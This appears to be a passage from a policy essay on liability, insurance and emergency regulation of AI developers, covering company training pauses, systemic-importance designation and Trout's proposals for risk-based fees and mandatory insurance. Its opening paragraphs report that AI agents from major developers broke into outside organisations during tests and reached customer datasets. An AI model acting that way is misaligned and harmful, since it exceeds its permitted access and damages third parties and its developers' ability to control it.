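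Pauses have probably cost the companies more than legal claims so far. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations during tests, paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After another incident in September, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. It then shelved a new model planned for release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

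The companies chose these pauses themselves, perhaps because they feared new laws, lawsuits, lost customers or another accident. This counts against the view that developers ignore safety unless ordered to act. But the companies also chose when to restart, and the pauses came after their agents had attacked outsiders. Without figures for what the delays cost, it is hard to say whether the losses were serious or small compared with the $10 billion suspension in the example.

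So far the response to these incidents looks like a backlash, with lawsuits, investigations and proposed restrictions but no rescue. But the harm was small, since SGGP reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, so the response is weak evidence of how officials would treat a developer after a disaster that damaged the whole economy.

### Would naming companies reassure their lenders?

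Economists warned GAO in 2010 that an official list of systemically important firms would show investors which ones the government would save. If that applied to AI, an emergency law might entrench the largest developers by letting them borrow more cheaply than competitors the law didn't cover.

The best comparison is with the non-bank financial companies that regulators designated after the 2008 crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that could place such a company under Federal Reserve supervision if its distress might threaten the financial system. The council designated the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife and the lender GE Capital in 2013 and 2014.

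MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge overturned its designation, partly because the council had not considered what designation would cost the company. GE Capital sold businesses until it had shrunk by more than half, and the council released it the same year. The council released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, which left no company on the list.

If lenders had treated the label as a firm promise of rescue, these companies would have had more reason to keep it. Their efforts to shed it suggest that any saving on interest was smaller than the cost of stricter supervision. But this doesn't prove that there was no saving, and officials never had to decide whether to rescue a company that carried the label.

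An AI developer might make a similar calculation. Suppose it has $10 billion of debt, a 4 percent yearly chance of failing, and lenders who would lose half their money if it did. If an official label raised the lenders' estimate of the chance of a rescue from 10 to 20 percent, they would accept 0.2 percentage points less interest, saving the company $20 million a year. If the same law created a 1 percent yearly chance of a suspension costing $10 billion, the company would lose an average of $100 million a year, so on these figures it would rather not be covered.

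The AI bills also identify companies by their spending, revenue or computing power, and by the potential danger of their models. Lenders can infer little from this about whether officials would protect a company's debts. They would learn more if a secretary declined to suspend a dangerous model because too many hospitals or banks relied on it. They could then reasonably conclude that officials would not let its developer close either.

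Governments can also come to depend on developers for money. In 2026, California attracted $366 billion of venture capital linked to the AI industry, half of it tied to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). This helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite this dependence. But a suit that asks for better monitoring puts little of that money at risk, while shutting down OpenAI's main products could cost the state a great deal.

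### Charging developers before an accident

If developers will expect help whatever the law says, the government could charge them for it in advance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed a programme in which the government would cover AI disasters too large for private insurers, and developers would have to pay for the protection. It would work as follows:

1. Every developer that trains a model above a set level of computing power must join.
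2. An agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, estimates the harm that each kind of disaster would cause.
3. Independent experts and the developers themselves answer a regular survey, perhaps yearly, about how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power.
4. The government uses the answers to set a fee, and each developer pays it for every training run.
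5. The fees help to fund research on AI safety.

In the worked example, suppose experts put the chance of the $200 billion accident at 2 percent without the safety measure and 1 percent with it. A fee equal to the expected harm would fall from $4 billion to $2 billion if the developer adopted the measure. That $2 billion saving equals society's gain, so the developer would be willing to spend $0.4 billion on the measure. Because payment is due before training, the developer could not avoid the fee by going bankrupt later.

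This depends on the fee falling when that particular developer becomes safer. Trout criticises the early federal indemnity programme for nuclear plants, which charged each plant a fixed rate per unit of maximum power, so an operator could pay less only by building a smaller plant. But he recommends basing the AI fee on computing power, which could cause a similar problem. Suppose five similar developers pay the same fee, one of them buys the measure, and experts then lower their estimate for the group by a fifth of a percentage point. Each developer saves $0.4 billion, which only covers the buyer's cost, while its four competitors save the same amount without spending anything. The survey would work better if it covered each company's models separately, although outside experts would then need to know a lot about how each company works.

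Developers would also want to give low estimates. Trout's remedy is a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than predicted. If 30 percent of respondents say a disaster is likely, but respondents had predicted that only 15 percent would, those 30 percent earn a bonus. People tend to think their own view is more common than others expect, so they do best by reporting it honestly, provided they believe most others will too.

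To protect the survey, Trout would make sure that most respondents were independent experts. The government could also ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, so that they affected only its competitors' fees. Trout accepts that respondents could still collude, and would fine those who did and reward whistleblowers.

The method encourages experts to answer honestly, but their answers can still be wrong. If nearly all of them underestimate a danger, the fee will be too low. An overestimate could make the fee so high that companies train their models in another country. Trout says the method needs more testing, and nobody has used it to set charges on this scale.

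His proposal for the research money would encourage developers to cooperate. It uses quadratic financing, which gives a project a larger public contribution when several developers support it than when one developer gives the same total. The formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to set the project's total funding, and the government pays the part the developers haven't covered. If four developers gave $1 million each, the government would add $12 million, but if one developer gave $4 million, it would add nothing. Developers could abuse this by agreeing to support one another's projects, so it too needs protection against collusion.

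Trout would also give the programme an expiry date, or make private companies take on more of the risk over time. Congress has renewed the terrorism programme four times, which shows that an expiry date is a weak safeguard on its own.

### Required insurance with a public layer above it

In 2025, Trout proposed making a few of the largest developers buy private insurance against specific catastrophes, with coverage limits of about $2 billion or more. The policies would have to cover the dangers that insurers usually exclude, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A developer could not use an insurer it owned, because a subsidiary would have little reason to challenge its parent.

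Insurers told him they might sell cover worth up to a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the limit. He expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, like the one nuclear operators own, and would threaten to make the insurance industry cover them jointly if they did not.

Suppose five developers formed a mutual insurer and one of them made a $2 billion claim. If the other four split it equally, each would pay $500 million. Like the nuclear operators, they would have a strong reason to inspect one another. But competitors might hesitate to open their systems to each other, and companies that expected to need leniency themselves might go easy on inspections.

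Private insurers' premiums alone would not change developers' decisions much. If the measure makes a $200 billion accident one percentage point less likely, an insurer that pays at most $2 billion of the loss saves only $20 million on average, so it could not offer a discount anywhere near the measure's $0.4 billion cost. But it could require the measure as a condition of cover, and a developer that needed cover to operate would have to comply.

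Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers could do this well. They argue that insurers have struggled to judge individual companies' cybersecurity and would find AI even harder to judge. They also found that cyber insurers sometimes hire lawyers who keep damaging findings confidential, which reduces claims without making anyone safer. Trout replies that insurers could at least charge more for large or risky operations, and that clear, strict liability would leave lawyers less to argue about. He also accepts that private inspectors might slow the government in building its own expertise.

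Most of the possible harm would exceed any private insurance limit. Trout and colleagues think that insurers could offer companies using AI agents billions in cover by 2030 if the industry shares data and standards. They suggest covering the largest disasters through a developers' mutual, government backstops and catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They warn that three model providers account for over 80 percent of business use, so a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims at once. Several of them work for insurers or AI developers, which would benefit from a larger market and a public guarantee.

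The effect on safety depends mainly on how the government charges for its layer of coverage. In the example, a $2 billion private policy leaves $198 billion of harm above it. The government might charge nothing in advance for covering this harm, just as the Treasury recovers its share of terrorism losses through a surcharge only after an attack. The developer would then have no more reason to buy the safety measure than before, and less reason if the government also protected the company's owners. A yearly charge that fell when inspectors found better safeguards could restore most of the missing incentive.

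An emergency certification could trigger payments from the public layer, as it does in the terrorism programme. The secretary would then have a reason to hesitate before stopping a dangerous model, because the same finding would commit public money. It would be safer for different officials to decide on the order and the payment, so that a secretary could suspend a model quickly without also deciding who should bear the loss.
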